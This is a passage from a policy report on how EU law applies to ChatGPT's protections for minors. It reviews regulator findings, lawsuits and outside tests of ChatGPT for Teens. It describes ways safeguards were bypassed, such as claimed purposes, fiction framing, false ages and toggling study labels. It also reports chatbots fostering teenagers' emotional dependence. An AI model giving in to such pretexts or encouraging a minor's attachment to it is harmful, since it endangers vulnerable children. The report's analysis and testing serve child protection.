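OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6. The Center for Countering Digital Hate said in May 2026 that it would test that model too, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026). The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), the most recent major test of ChatGPT with teenagers' accounts, rated the new ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk.

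### eSafety's inquiry into four companion services

A regulator can get information from companies that outside testers can't, such as how many people they employ to work on safety. In October 2025, eSafety required the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI to explain how they had protected children between July and September. It published their answers in March 2026.

None of the four had robust age checks, according to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. They relied on app store ratings or on users stating their own age, so children could reach features meant for adults. The table lists other findings. "No gap reported" means eSafety did not list the company among those that fell short.

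| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages | Yes | No | No | No |
| Checked users' messages and the chatbot's replies on all models | No gap reported | Messages only | No | No |
| Had dedicated safety staff or moderators | No gap reported | No gap reported | No | No |
| Searched all models for safety failures | No gap reported | No gap reported | No | No |
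| Australian children who had ever used it | 5% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Some services responded to messages about self-harm without offering help. When Chai flagged a message as inappropriate, it switched to a model trained to tell the user so. A child who had just admitted to hurting themselves could therefore receive a reprimand. Chub AI did not try to detect such messages.

The worst gaps in safeguards were in the services that the fewest children use. In eSafety's survey, the source of the last row, 0.3% of Australian children had tried Nomi. That is about six of the 1,950 children questioned, so the true share is very uncertain but clearly small. Character.AI, with far more young users, had more safeguards but also more confirmed complaints. In three months, it received 642 reports about self-harm from users worldwide that it confirmed as breaches of its rules, compared with 28 at Chai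 and 2 at Nomi. These counts depend on how many people use a service and how easily they can report something, so Nomi's low count is not evidence that it is safe.

The inquiry seems to have changed the companies' behaviour. eSafety reports that Character.AI introduced age checks in Australia in early 2026 and removed the chat function for under-18s. Chub AI withdrew from the country, Chai now requires a paid subscription to chat, and Nomi promised further age checks. A paid subscription will keep some children out, but it does not verify age, since a child may have a bank card or use a parent's. Australian codes that took effect on 9 March 2026 also require companion chatbots to keep sexual and self-harm material from children and to provide crisis information.

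These answers are strong evidence of missing safeguards, because companies have little reason to invent their own failings. They contain no information on what happened to any child.

### The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

Court cases give the most direct evidence about individual children, because families can often produce the conversations. But a complaint is one side's account, and lawyers select the passages that help their case. It is also much harder to show that a chatbot's replies caused a teenager's death than to show that the replies were terrible.

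The first prominent case concerned a companion chatbot from Character.AI. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. According to O'Brien and Ortutay, she alleged that the chatbot drew him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his death. Character.AI argued that its chatbot's output was protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let most of the case proceed. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and others brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused a death. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October, which puts most private claims still pending against it on hold, as such filings generally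 do in the United States.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025. That August, his parents brought the first such case against OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about suicide methods. They also allege that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that no one intervened.

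OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms by getting around safeguards and using ChatGPT without a parent's permission. The 100 referrals count in OpenAI's favour, but they also suggest that pointing a teenager to a helpline is not enough if the conversation carries on as before. The argument about parental permission is weaker, since ChatGPT did not check for it.

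Mathias Habib died by suicide at 15 after three months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his family sued in October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says that he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical discussions that convinced him life was suffering. If this is accurate, a test made up of explicit questions about self-harm would not have detected the problem.

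Tech Justice Law expects the Habib case to join the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a San Francisco proceeding that combines many private suits against OpenAI. The suits centre on the design and release of GPT-4o, the model tested in *Fake Friend*. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the families were still finding out in late 2026 whether they could hold OpenAI legally responsible.

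US states have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge in the October suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. This may be easier to prove than a wrongful death, because it depends on what OpenAI told the public and what it knew. The states also accuse OpenAI of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent. The eight suits share lawyers and contain long identical passages, so they are not eight independent investigations.

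### How safeguards fail in conversation

A chatbot produces each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. After it has played a sympathetic friend for a hundred messages, the most natural next message is another sympathetic one, and the training that would have made it stop at the start of the chat has less influence. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows.

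Common Sense Media found that chatbots also handle messages somewhat independently and lose track of warning signs that are far apart. A boy might mention that he sleeps two hours a night, then that he is leaving school, and later that he has a special mission. Each remark could be innocent, but a psychiatrist who heard all three would think of mania.

Memory can make this worse by carrying a harmful theme into new conversations. Common Sense Media's *Meta AI Companions Unsafe for Kids* reports that Meta AI remembered details such as extreme weight-loss goals and kept bringing them up.

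**Claimed purposes.** *Fake Friend* found that when ChatGPT refused a request, saying that it was "for a presentation" or "for a friend" was often enough to get an answer. GPT-5 accepted the same excuse in the Dublin test and offered to turn its replies into slides. Claiming to write fiction works in a similar way, and Adam Raine's parents say that he learned to describe his questions as material for a story. Chatbots can't check such claims, and many are true. Pupils do give presentations on eating disorders, and a chatbot that refused all such requests would be of little use. It would be safer to judge a reply by what a reader could do with it, because dangerous instructions are just as dangerous when they are requested for a presentation.

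**False ages.** In 2025 anyone could open a ChatGPT account by entering a birth date that made them at least 13, so an 11-year-old only had to lie. But the personas in *Fake Friend* gave their age as 13 and still received harmful answers. According to O'Brien and Ortutay, ChatGPT appeared to ignore the birth date when one persona asked about alcohol. Better age checks would not have helped in these tests, because OpenAI already had the personas' ages and ChatGPT did not act on them.

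Researchers demonstrated all three failures in ChatGPT, although mostly in versions from 2025. Three of the companion services that eSafety examined offered no help after detecting self-harm, whereas even the old ChatGPT frequently gave out hotline numbers. The sexual relationship alleged in the Setzer case also involved a companion chatbot. Role play makes the problem of fiction harder on such services. A ChatGPT user has to invent a story to get around a refusal, but Character.AI is built for role play, so a child who writes there about wanting to die may be speaking as a character or as themselves.

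## What the Digital Services Act requires of ChatGPT for minors

The DSA's strictest duties start to apply around the turn of the year. OpenAI must then assess how ChatGPT could harm minors in the EU, take effective steps against those harms, and let outsiders check both the assessment and the steps. The duties concern how the service works as a whole, so a harmful reply to a child would not by itself breach them. The rules have two weak points: the DSA's most specific rule on children binds online platforms but not search engines, and lawyers disagree about whether the duties cover a conversation in which ChatGPT never searches the web.

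### Assessing and reducing the risks

Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires OpenAI to identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks in the EU that stem from the design, functioning or use of its service. OpenAI must complete the first assessment by the day the duties start to apply and repeat it at least once a year.

The article's list of risks mentions minors twice. OpenAI has to look for negative effects on children's rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and for "any actual or foreseeable negative effects" on the protection of minors. The list also includes serious consequences for anyone's physical and mental well-being. Because foreseeable effects count, OpenAI has to look for risks to children even without proof that ChatGPT has injured a child. The simulated-account tests and the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths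 make several harms foreseeable, though they don't show how common those harms are.

The assessment must consider both the severity and the probability of a risk. This matters for a chatbot because the worst conversations are probably rare. If one child in a hundred asks ChatGPT about extreme dieting, a harmful answer is still a severe risk, and OpenAI couldn't dismiss it just because few children ask.

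Article 34 also lists factors that can raise or lower the risks: algorithms, content moderation, terms of use and their enforcement, advertising, and data handling. For ChatGPT, these would plausibly include the model's tendency to agree with users, the minimum age of 13, and the memory feature, which can bring a worry from one chat into the next.

OpenAI must carry out an extra assessment before it launches any function likely to have a "critical impact" on the risks. The law firm Slaughter and May expects assessment to be more dynamic for AI companies than for older services, because AI models and features change quickly and there is little guidance. It is unclear, for instance, whether a new model that only sounds warmer than the last one would need an extra assessment. ChatGPT for Teens did not need one because OpenAI launched it before the duties began, but the first yearly assessment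 should cover it.

Article 35 requires OpenAI to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. These can include changing the design of the service, testing its algorithms, and protecting children's rights through age verification, parental controls and tools that help minors report abuse or get support. Bassini suggests in Il Sole 24 Ore that the Commission could also require emergency mechanisms for users in immediate danger.

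The law says only that the measures "may include" these examples. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, goes further in its yearly report on systemic risks, writing that the DSA requires the child-specific measures. Under Article 35's wording, OpenAI could omit parental controls if it reduced the same risks in another way, but whatever measures it chooses must be effective. It would be hard to defend a safeguard that works as ChatGPT's did in the *Fake Friend* test, where it often gave a hotline number and then a dangerous plan.

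### Audits, data for researchers and fines

Article 37 requires OpenAI to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor's opinion on its compliance can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", OpenAI has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. The auditor can't have sold OpenAI related services in the previous year or charge a fee that depends on the result. But *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) points out that companies choose their own auditors. Article 37 also doesn't require the auditor to test ChatGPT's safeguards by posing as a 13-year-old, although that would be an obvious way to find out whether they work.

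Article 40 could do more to fill the gaps in the evidence about children. It lets vetted researchers request a company's internal data to study systemic risks, including risks to minors, or the measures against those risks. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, decides on requests for OpenAI's data.

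Researchers could request data on, for example, how often users OpenAI believes are minors bring up self-harm or eating disorders, and how many of ChatGPT's replies break OpenAI's rules. Nobody outside the company has these figures now. OpenAI could ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. Because the conversations are personal and often very sensitive, researchers are more likely to receive totals than transcripts.

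This kind of access has started slowly. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and the applicants withdrew six of them. More encouragingly, Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, is using the same right to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers have a separate right to data publicly visible on a service's interface, but this is of little use for studying children's private chats.

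Under Article 74, a company that breaks these rules can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A poor risk assessment is itself a breach, so the Commission does not have to prove that a particular child was harmed. In May 2026, it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risks from illegal products. The fine came two years after Temu's designation, according to PPC Land's timeline. At the same pace, a first fine for ChatGPT would come in late summer 2028.

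### When the public can first read the assessment

Article 42 obliges OpenAI to send its risk assessment to the Commission and the Irish regulator without undue delay once it is complete. The public may have to wait much longer, because OpenAI need not publish it until three months after it receives the audit report. If the Commission notified OpenAI on the day of the designation, and the first audit takes the full year, the latest date is:

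31 August 2026 + 4 months (duties begin) + 12 months (audit) + 3 months (publication) = 31 March 2028

The first services in this tier followed a similar timetable. The Commission designated them in April 2023, their first assessments were due that August, and those assessments became public in November 2024.

OpenAI is free to publish its reports earlier, but the spring of 2028 is the safer expectation. The law requires providers to send their reports to the regulators "without undue delay" and sets a separate deadline for publication. The European Board for Digital Services, however, writes that providers must publish their reports "without undue delay" upon completion, which would mean early 2027. OpenAI may remove confidential information from the public version as long as it gives the regulators the full text and its reasons for the removals.

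By then the assessment could be 15 months old. OpenAI moved from GPT-5 to GPT-6 in less time than that, so parents and researchers might be reading about safeguards in a model that children no longer use.

Within two months of the duties taking effect, or by about the end of February 2027, OpenAI must publish a content moderation report that includes the average number of users in each member state. The law doesn't require a breakdown by age, so the number of children will still be missing.

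### The gap in Article 28

Article 28 of the DSA covers the protection of minors online. Its first paragraph requires providers to take suitable measures to give minors strong privacy and keep them safe on their service. The second bans adverts based on profiling, the automated analysis of someone's personal data, when the provider is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. Both paragraphs apply to online platforms, which store what users post and spread it to the public, and neither mentions search engines.

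This is probably deliberate. Where the European Parliament and Council wanted a rule to cover both kinds of service, they named both, as in Article 24's duty to publish user numbers. As worded, Article 28 does not apply to ChatGPT as a search engine.

The European Commission has not said otherwise. When it announced the designations, it noted that each service was already subject to the general obligations for its own category, which for ChatGPT is search engines. The Board also describes Article 28 as a rule for online platforms.

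Commentators have mostly ignored the gap. PPC Land lists the ban on profiled adverts among the rules that apply to all three services because of their designation. It is doubtful that the ban applies to ChatGPT, and designation would not be the reason if it did, because Article 28 binds platforms whether or not the Commission has designated them. Slaughter and May's account of the new duties does not mention Article 28, and neither does *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, by another law firm, Burges Salmon. These omissions are consistent with the narrow reading, but neither firm argues for it.

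The ban on profiled adverts has become more relevant since 24 August, when OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in 31 European markets, choosing them partly by the topic of the conversation. For its American test, OpenAI said it would not show adverts to users it knows or predicts to be minors. If it does the same in Europe, the lack of a ban will make little difference to the teenagers it identifies. But OpenAI can change this policy without any change in the law.

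Designation makes ChatGPT's advertising easier to examine. OpenAI must consider its advertising system in its risk assessment and, under Article 39, keep a public archive of the adverts it shows. Olaizola Rosenblat wants that archive to include the hints advertisers give OpenAI about which conversations suit their products. If a 15-year-old whom ChatGPT takes for an adult asks about losing weight, researchers could use these hints to see which companies had asked to appear in such conversations. She thinks OpenAI might object that the hints describe conversations, while the law refers to adverts aimed at groups of people.

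Article 25, which forbids manipulative interface design, has the same limit as Article 28. Some companion apps try to make users feel guilty when they say goodbye. If ChatGPT did this, Article 25 would not forbid it, but OpenAI would still have to treat it as a risk under Article 34.

Part of ChatGPT might nevertheless be an online platform. Paying users can set up custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions, and make them available to everyone. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that publishing one spreads a user's content to the public, much as a post on social media does. The paper doesn't discuss Article 28, but it would follow that OpenAI has to protect minors who use custom GPTs, even without 45 million users, because the article doesn't require that many. OpenAI could reply that custom GPTs are a minor feature of a larger service,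 which the DSA exempts in some circumstances. Even if the paper is right, this protection wouldn't cover a child's ordinary ChatGPT conversations, since they aren't public.

The general duties in Articles 34 and 35 cover much of the same ground, which narrows the gap. But the Commission has no chatbot equivalent of the Article 28 guidelines it published in July 2025, which it uses to judge whether platforms protect minors well enough, so ChatGPT lacks a clear standard to meet. Article 28 also says platforms do not have to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor. Article 35 does not say this and lists age verification among its examples, so OpenAI could come under more pressure to check ages than an ordinary platform does.

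### Search only, or the whole of ChatGPT

If the new duties apply only to ChatGPT's search feature, they would not cover many of the conversations that worry people most. For example, a child who tells ChatGPT about a bad day may never trigger a search.

The argument for the narrow reading starts with the definition of a search engine, which must let people search, in principle, all websites. "Only some specific features of ChatGPT can be strictly considered as search," Joan Barata, a visiting professor at Católica University in Porto, said before the designation, as quoted in Inside Telecom's *Europe’s Digital Dilemma and the Long Road to Regulating ChatGPT*. Barata would also separate tools that help people search from tools that write elaborate answers, even when those answers start from a search. That could exclude a good deal of what ChatGPT does with the web. The strongest fact in favour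 of the narrow reading is that the designation rests on OpenAI's user count, which covers only search.

The Commission has looked at services one feature at a time before. It designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because Channels, a broadcasting feature, had 51.7 million users, and it left out private messages, as it had with Snapchat. The comparison with ChatGPT is limited, because private messages are correspondence between people, which there are separate legal reasons to leave out, whereas a child chatting with ChatGPT is talking to the company's own product.

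Lorente and Gardhouse make the most ambitious case for covering all of ChatGPT. They argue that it serves the same function with or without the web, because either way a person asks a question and gets an answer drawn from a vast store of text. Training compresses much of the internet into a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its replies, and they compare drawing on these to looking something up in an index. In their view, excluding users because of how ChatGPT finds its answer would put form over substance.

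They cite the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, for support. One of its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, says that a chatbot can count as a search engine. But the recital describes a chatbot that "performs searches of, in principle, all websites" and then works the results into its answer, which fits ChatGPT only when it searches the web. The analogy with an index is also strained, because a model comforting a lonely teenager is hardly retrieving anything.

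Lorente and Gardhouse also say that 46% of ChatGPT queries use search. If that were right, more than half of all use would fall outside a search-only rule. But they credit the figure to a Forbes article whose listed title is about company culture, so it is hard to trace and is weak evidence.

Vermeulen and Lemoine offer a simpler argument for covering ordinary chat, which does not depend on chat being a search engine. Chat could be one of the "related systems" that Article 34 also covers. Even if it isn't, they argue, OpenAI must examine how it designs and trains the model, because that also shapes the search answers. A model that flatters teenagers does so with or without a web search, so a proper assessment of search would have to cover much of the behaviour that matters in chat.

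The way the product works also favours a broad reading. Olaizola Rosenblat explains that users no longer have to select a search mode, because ChatGPT automatically searches the web when a question calls for it. Under a search-only rule, a child's protection would depend on whether ChatGPT searched the web, which the child doesn't decide and may not notice. A company could also reduce its duties by having the chatbot search less often.

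The Commission's statements suggest the broad reading but do not settle the matter. In October 2025 it said that large AI models could come under the DSA if they were part of a service it had already designated, according to Agence Europe. ChatGPT is now a designated service, and OpenAI's models run inside it. In July 2026 the press still described the plan as designating ChatGPT's "search function", as in The Next Web's *ChatGPT is about to become the first AI chatbot*, but in August the Commission designated "ChatGPT" and called it a hybrid. The Commission also claimed powers over related systems, where applicable, which supports the broad reading too.

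As of February 2026, no court had interpreted the definition of a search engine for generative AI, according to the essay on Verfassungsblog. The essay also noted that the Commission had considered substance over formal labels when it fined the social network X in December 2025. The related-systems argument seems the strongest, because it rests on the words of Article 34 and doesn't stretch the meaning of "search". OpenAI did not contest the label of hybrid service, according to Olaizola Rosenblat, but it could still dispute how far the duties reach.

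### One question, with and without a search

Suppose a 14-year-old girl asks ChatGPT how to lose five kilos before the summer. ChatGPT could search the web, summarise three pages on dieting and link to them, or it could write a meal plan from what it learned in training. The table shows how the law applies to each response.

| Rule | With a web search | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce risks to minors and well-being (DSA, Articles 34 and 35) | Applies | Disputed |
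| Yearly audit of those duties (Article 37) | Applies | Disputed |
| Data for vetted researchers (Article 40) | Applies | Disputed |
| Public archive, if an advert appears (Article 39) | Applies | Disputed |
| High level of protection for minors, no profiled adverts (Article 28) | Does not apply, on the wording | Does not apply, on the wording |
| Ban on exploiting vulnerability due to age (AI Act, Article 5) | Applies | Applies |
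| Data protection law | Applies | Applies |

Because the Act applies, OpenAI must have considered how ChatGPT handles questions like this girl's and taken effective steps against the dangers. A bad answer to her would not in itself be illegal. But if researchers found that ChatGPT regularly gave 14-year-olds starvation diets and OpenAI's assessment ignored the problem, the Commission would have a strong case.

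The distinction becomes harder to maintain if the girl continues the conversation. After reading the summary, she writes that she has been skipping lunch and feels dizzy, and ChatGPT answers without searching. On the narrow reading, the duties cover her harmless first question but not the message that should have caused alarm. On the broad reading, OpenAI has to assess the whole conversation, including whether ChatGPT connected the second message to the first.

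### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act regulates AI systems and the models behind them, so it applies whether or not ChatGPT searched the web. Since February 2025, its Article 5 has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies when a system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be the system's purpose or only its effect, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that the company meant to harm children. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

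This prohibition is more serious than anything the DSA says about minors, but much harder to use. One reckless meal plan is bad advice but probably not exploitation. A chatbot that told a lonely 14-year-old it was the only one who understood her, kept her talking when she wanted to stop and encouraged her to eat less would be closer to exploitation. The regulator would still have to show that the chatbot changed her behaviour and that significant harm was at least likely. Under the DSA, the regulator would only have to show that OpenAI had failed to assess or reduce such a risk.

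The AI Act also requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Most teenagers know that ChatGPT is a program, so this rule does little for the girl in the example. The experiment with warmer and more neutral chatbots suggests that children can feel close to a chatbot even when they know it is a program.

The AI Act also requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", but there the term refers to large-scale dangers from a model's capabilities, whereas the DSA is about how people use a service. Another recital says that when a model is part of a designated search engine or platform, the DSA's risk management applies, and the corresponding AI Act duties should normally count as fulfilled. The DSA assessment is therefore likely to be the main one for children. Burges Salmon warns that the two sets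 of duties "do not map neatly" onto each other, and that companies will need substantial effort to work out where they overlap.

### What child-rights advocates and industry want

The DSA requires OpenAI to assess ChatGPT's effects on minors but does not specify a method. Child-rights advocates recommend a child-rights impact assessment. In 2021 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child called on governments to require companies to carry out these assessments and publish the results. UNICEF also promotes the method for digital products. The assessor works with children to examine how a product affects each right in the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, including protection from harm, privacy and access to information, for children of different ages and circumstances.

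Such an assessment covers benefits as well as harms. If ChatGPT refused to discuss self-harm with anyone under 18, it would give fewer dangerous answers, but it might also turn away a teenager who has told nobody else. Article 35 similarly requires providers to consider how their safeguards affect fundamental rights. Under one of the DSA's recitals, companies should also test their assumptions with the groups most affected and involve those groups' representatives where appropriate, but this does not oblige them to ask any teenagers.

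The assessments that companies already produce tend to be narrower. In its 2025 assessment, quoted by the European Board for Digital Services, Google considered behavioural addiction in minors, the use of their data for advertising and unnecessary limits on their access to Search. The risk to minors it rated highest was that children below the minimum age would get into services not meant for them and see harmful or unsuitable content. If OpenAI did the same, it would concentrate on keeping out under-13s. But in *Fake Friend*, ChatGPT gave dangerous answers to personas aged 13, who were old enough to use it.

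Civil-society groups that contributed to the Board's report asked for closer attention to design. Some pointed out that features can be harmless separately but harmful together. Memory, warmth and a habit of agreeing would be a natural combination to examine in a chatbot. The groups also listed suggested queries among the features that can draw young people into compulsive use of social media. These queries resemble the offers to continue that GPT-5 added to almost every reply in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test. The Board mentions concerns about chatbots and minors' mental well-being only in general terms, and says the practices it describes are not guidance on how to comply.

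Industry's main objection is the cost. The research arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include large technology companies, estimates that compliance costs a single large platform $150 million, according to Verfassungsblog. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, gives a higher estimate of €260 million a year. Both estimates cover all of the Act's duties, not just those concerning minors.

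A related objection is that expensive rules protect the companies that can afford them. A Verfassungsblog article supports the designation but acknowledges this concern, citing research that found the GDPR reduced the profits of small IT firms by 12.1% and those of large firms by 4.6%. The article also acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the GDPR applies to everyone, while the DSA's top tier starts at 45 million users. A new chatbot would have years to grow before it faced these costs, although the prospect of them might still put off some investors.

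For minors in particular, the cost argument is not very persuasive, because OpenAI already estimates users' ages, offers parental controls and tests how its models respond to people in distress. The DSA mostly adds an obligation to show that these protections work.

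## OpenAI's protections for teenagers and how they performed in tests

ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026, is ordinary ChatGPT with extra restrictions and study tools. In the most thorough outside test so far, it refused explicit sexual role play and generally withheld dangerous instructions. But it often failed to direct teenagers in crisis to professional help, and parents received very few alerts. OpenAI disputes the alert findings, and its objection may explain some of them.

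### From parental controls to a teen mode

In September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company began letting parents link their accounts to a teenager's. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a linked parent could block the teenager from using ChatGPT at set times ("Quiet Hours"), turn off features such as voice and memory, and receive an alert if the teenager showed signs of acute distress. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages, so that some protections would apply even if parents did nothing.

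According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the teen mode starts automatically for anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom OpenAI's software estimates to be under 18. The software considers patterns of use and the topics the user discusses. When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT is supposed to default to the safer experience. Robbie Torney, head of AI assessments at Common Sense Media, pointed out in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that OpenAI has not published how often the software is wrong.

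The teen mode restricts graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent role play, and content that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting. Teenagers can't turn this filter off, though a linked parent may be able to.

To make ChatGPT less like a friend, OpenAI revised the under-18 section of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI says that ChatGPT should now avoid using romantic language with minors, making them emotionally dependent on it, or suggesting that it is conscious or has feelings. Teenagers should also see reminders that they are talking to an AI and reminders to take breaks. But they can still choose how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. Torney and Radesky warn in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that this option may work against the new rules. In an experiment by Kim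 and colleagues, a few sympathetic sentences were enough to make children feel closer to a chatbot, which supports this concern.

Study mode offers hints and questions for schoolwork instead of finished answers. A teenager or linked parent can schedule Study Hours, when new chats start in Study mode. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes reminders that appear when a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment.

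According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, parents whose accounts are linked to their teenager's may receive an alert when trained reviewers find a serious self-harm concern or signs of disordered eating, or when OpenAI permanently closes the teenager's account over violence. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Engadget that the company aims to notify parents within an hour. Either the parent or the teenager can end the link, but OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager does so.

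### What teenagers in the EU get

European teenagers who give their real age should get the teen mode. OpenAI rolled it out worldwide, and its help page from early December, *ChatGPT for Teens*, lists no excluded countries.

It is less clear whether OpenAI estimates ages in the EU. In January, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) said that age prediction would begin there "in the coming weeks". In April, the company told European online-safety centres that the EU rollout was coming soon, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with OpenAI*. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT for Teens is live* reported that OpenAI's help page still said "in the coming weeks" on the day ChatGPT for Teens launched.

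By late November, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* no longer included that line. The page now says that people in Italy who verify their age are exempt from age prediction, an exemption that would make little sense if OpenAI did not use age prediction there. The system is therefore probably running in at least part of the EU, though the page does not announce a European launch. Where it isn't running, a 13-year-old who signs up as an adult will get the adult version.

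### OpenAI's case for access

In May 2026, three months before the designation, OpenAI published its proposals for European law. OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026) has five pillars:

1. Recognise the benefits of AI and encourage responsible use in education, led by teachers.
2. Require companies to give minors an age-appropriate experience, using age checks that collect little sensitive data and stronger protection when a user's age is uncertain.
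3. Make companies identify and reduce risks to minors through safety policies for under-18s.
4. Protect minors from manipulative and deceptive output, including output that encourages emotional overreliance or secrecy from parents.
5. Set common standards for parental controls, and alert linked parents by default if a teenager expresses suicidal intent.

OpenAI argues that access to safe AI "should be seen as a right". It says today's teenagers will study and work with AI, so they should learn to use it well instead of being kept away from it. It also says social media was designed to capture attention, while AI is a tool for learning and building. The company therefore wants lawmakers to treat the two differently and address specific dangers, such as emotional dependence, through design.

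The point about learning fits the surveys, in which schoolwork is among the most common uses. The contrast with social media is less convincing because many children also use assistants for personal or social reasons, and GPT-5 routinely prompted testers to continue the conversation. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in ensuring that rules written for social media don't apply to ChatGPT.

The blueprint does not include independent audits. The Parents and Kids Safe AI Act, an American proposal that OpenAI is developing with Common Sense Media, would require one every year. The DSA already requires audits of ChatGPT, so the omission would matter mainly for smaller chatbots outside the law's top tier.

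### The October 2026 assessment

Common Sense Media's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, published *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) on 7 October. The report rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18, the worst of its five ratings. It asked OpenAI to stop marketing the product and keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it could offer a safe experience.

Common Sense Media has ties to OpenAI beyond the American bill. It advised OpenAI on the 2025 parental controls and receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The Youth AI Safety Institute says it has complete editorial independence. The rating does not seem lenient, despite the funding from OpenAI.

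Its testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half between 13 July and 17 August and half between 25 August and 28 September. They used the same prompts and the same kinds of accounts in both rounds to see what the launch had changed. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen mode did not necessarily cause the differences. All the accounts were American, so the European version was not tested.

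ChatGPT refused all the romantic and sexual role play that testers explicitly requested, but it had also done so before the launch. It generally withheld self-harm methods and restrictive diets. On a 13-year-old's account, it refused to give a minimum calorie number and told the girl to talk to her mother and see a paediatrician. These replies are much better than many in *Fake Friend*, but the prompts were different, so the failure rates can't be compared. The testers found no adverts on 13-year-olds' free accounts, though ChatGPT frequently recommended products with prices and links.

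Less explicit requests got past the limits. ChatGPT said it would not role-play someone threatening to harm themselves with a gun, then began the scene in its next sentence. It refused a request for a kiss but answered "Are you cheating on me?" in the role of a partner.

The rules against friend-like behaviour had little effect on ChatGPT's replies. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran 168 prompts about relationships and development on the accounts of a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, and most replies were much the same before and after the launch. ChatGPT still claimed to have a favourite colour. When a tester mentioned that friends were worried about how much the tester talked to ChatGPT, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." ChatGPT usually recommended talking to a trusted adult when another person posed the risk, but rarely did so when the problem was the teenager's attachment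 to ChatGPT.

The study tools were easy to avoid. With Study mode off, homework reminders appeared in 91% of runs, but ChatGPT then completed all 80 assignments, up from about 80% of assignments before the launch. During Study Hours, a teenager could get the answer by deleting the "@study" label from a message. OpenAI accurately describes Study Hours as a default, so this is mainly a problem for parents who expect a restriction that teenagers can't bypass. Quiet Hours block access, but changing the device's time zone gets around them.

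The testers tried to trigger age prediction by opening several accounts with a stated age of 19 and sending about 1,000 prompts over seven days. They mentioned puberty, middle school and, eventually, being 13. ChatGPT acknowledged that the user was 13 but never switched to the teen mode. Seven days may be too short for a system that relies partly on patterns of use. But OpenAI says it uses safer settings when it is in doubt about a user's age, and a user saying they are 13 should at least create that doubt. In *Fake Friend*, too, ChatGPT had a user's age but did not act on it.

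### Replies to teenagers in crisis

Three psychiatrists judged in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for professional help or a crisis line. Testers sent these prompts from 13-year-olds' linked accounts before and after the launch.

| What the reply contained | Before launch (%) | After launch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to talk to a trusted adult | 87 | 94 |
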